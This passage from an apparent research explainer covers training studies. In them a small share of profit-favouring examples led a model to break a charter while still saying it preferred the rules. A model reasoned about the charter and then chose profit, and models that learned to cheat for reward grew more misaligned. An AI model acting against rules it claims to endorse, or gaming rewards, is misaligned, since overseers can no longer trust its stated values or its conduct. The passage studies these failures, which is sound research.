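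The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the assistant chose profit over the charter. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, it still described the rules correctly and claimed to prefer them to profit.

Only two per cent of the examples could distinguish the motives, but all of those favoured profit, and the other 98 per cent were equally consistent with either motive. Raters' mistakes could have a similar effect. If lawyers usually prefer summaries that serve them in court, most of their choices could be explained either by that use or by a taste for polish. A few comparisons in which they chose polish over accuracy might then determine which of the two the model learns.

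Baines and colleagues also tested two of the charter's seven rules that appeared in the documents but not in the task examples. The larger model followed these two rules 53 per cent of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19 per cent after reading unrelated documents. A smaller model improved only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing models following them. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model often considered the charter in its written reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the most profitable crew anyway.

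*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar separation between belief and behaviour. Models that learned to cheat for reward became more misaligned in other situations. Prompts that presented the cheating as acceptable during training largely prevented this. Documents teaching that cheating for reward was compatible with good conduct did not have that effect, even though the model kept that belief in debate and under hostile questioning.

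This also affects how to interpret Højmark's method, which relies on models acting on beliefs they learned from documents. If planting a belief about the grader doesn't change a model's behavior, the model may not be optimizing for the grader's approval, or the documents may not have given it a belief it acts on.
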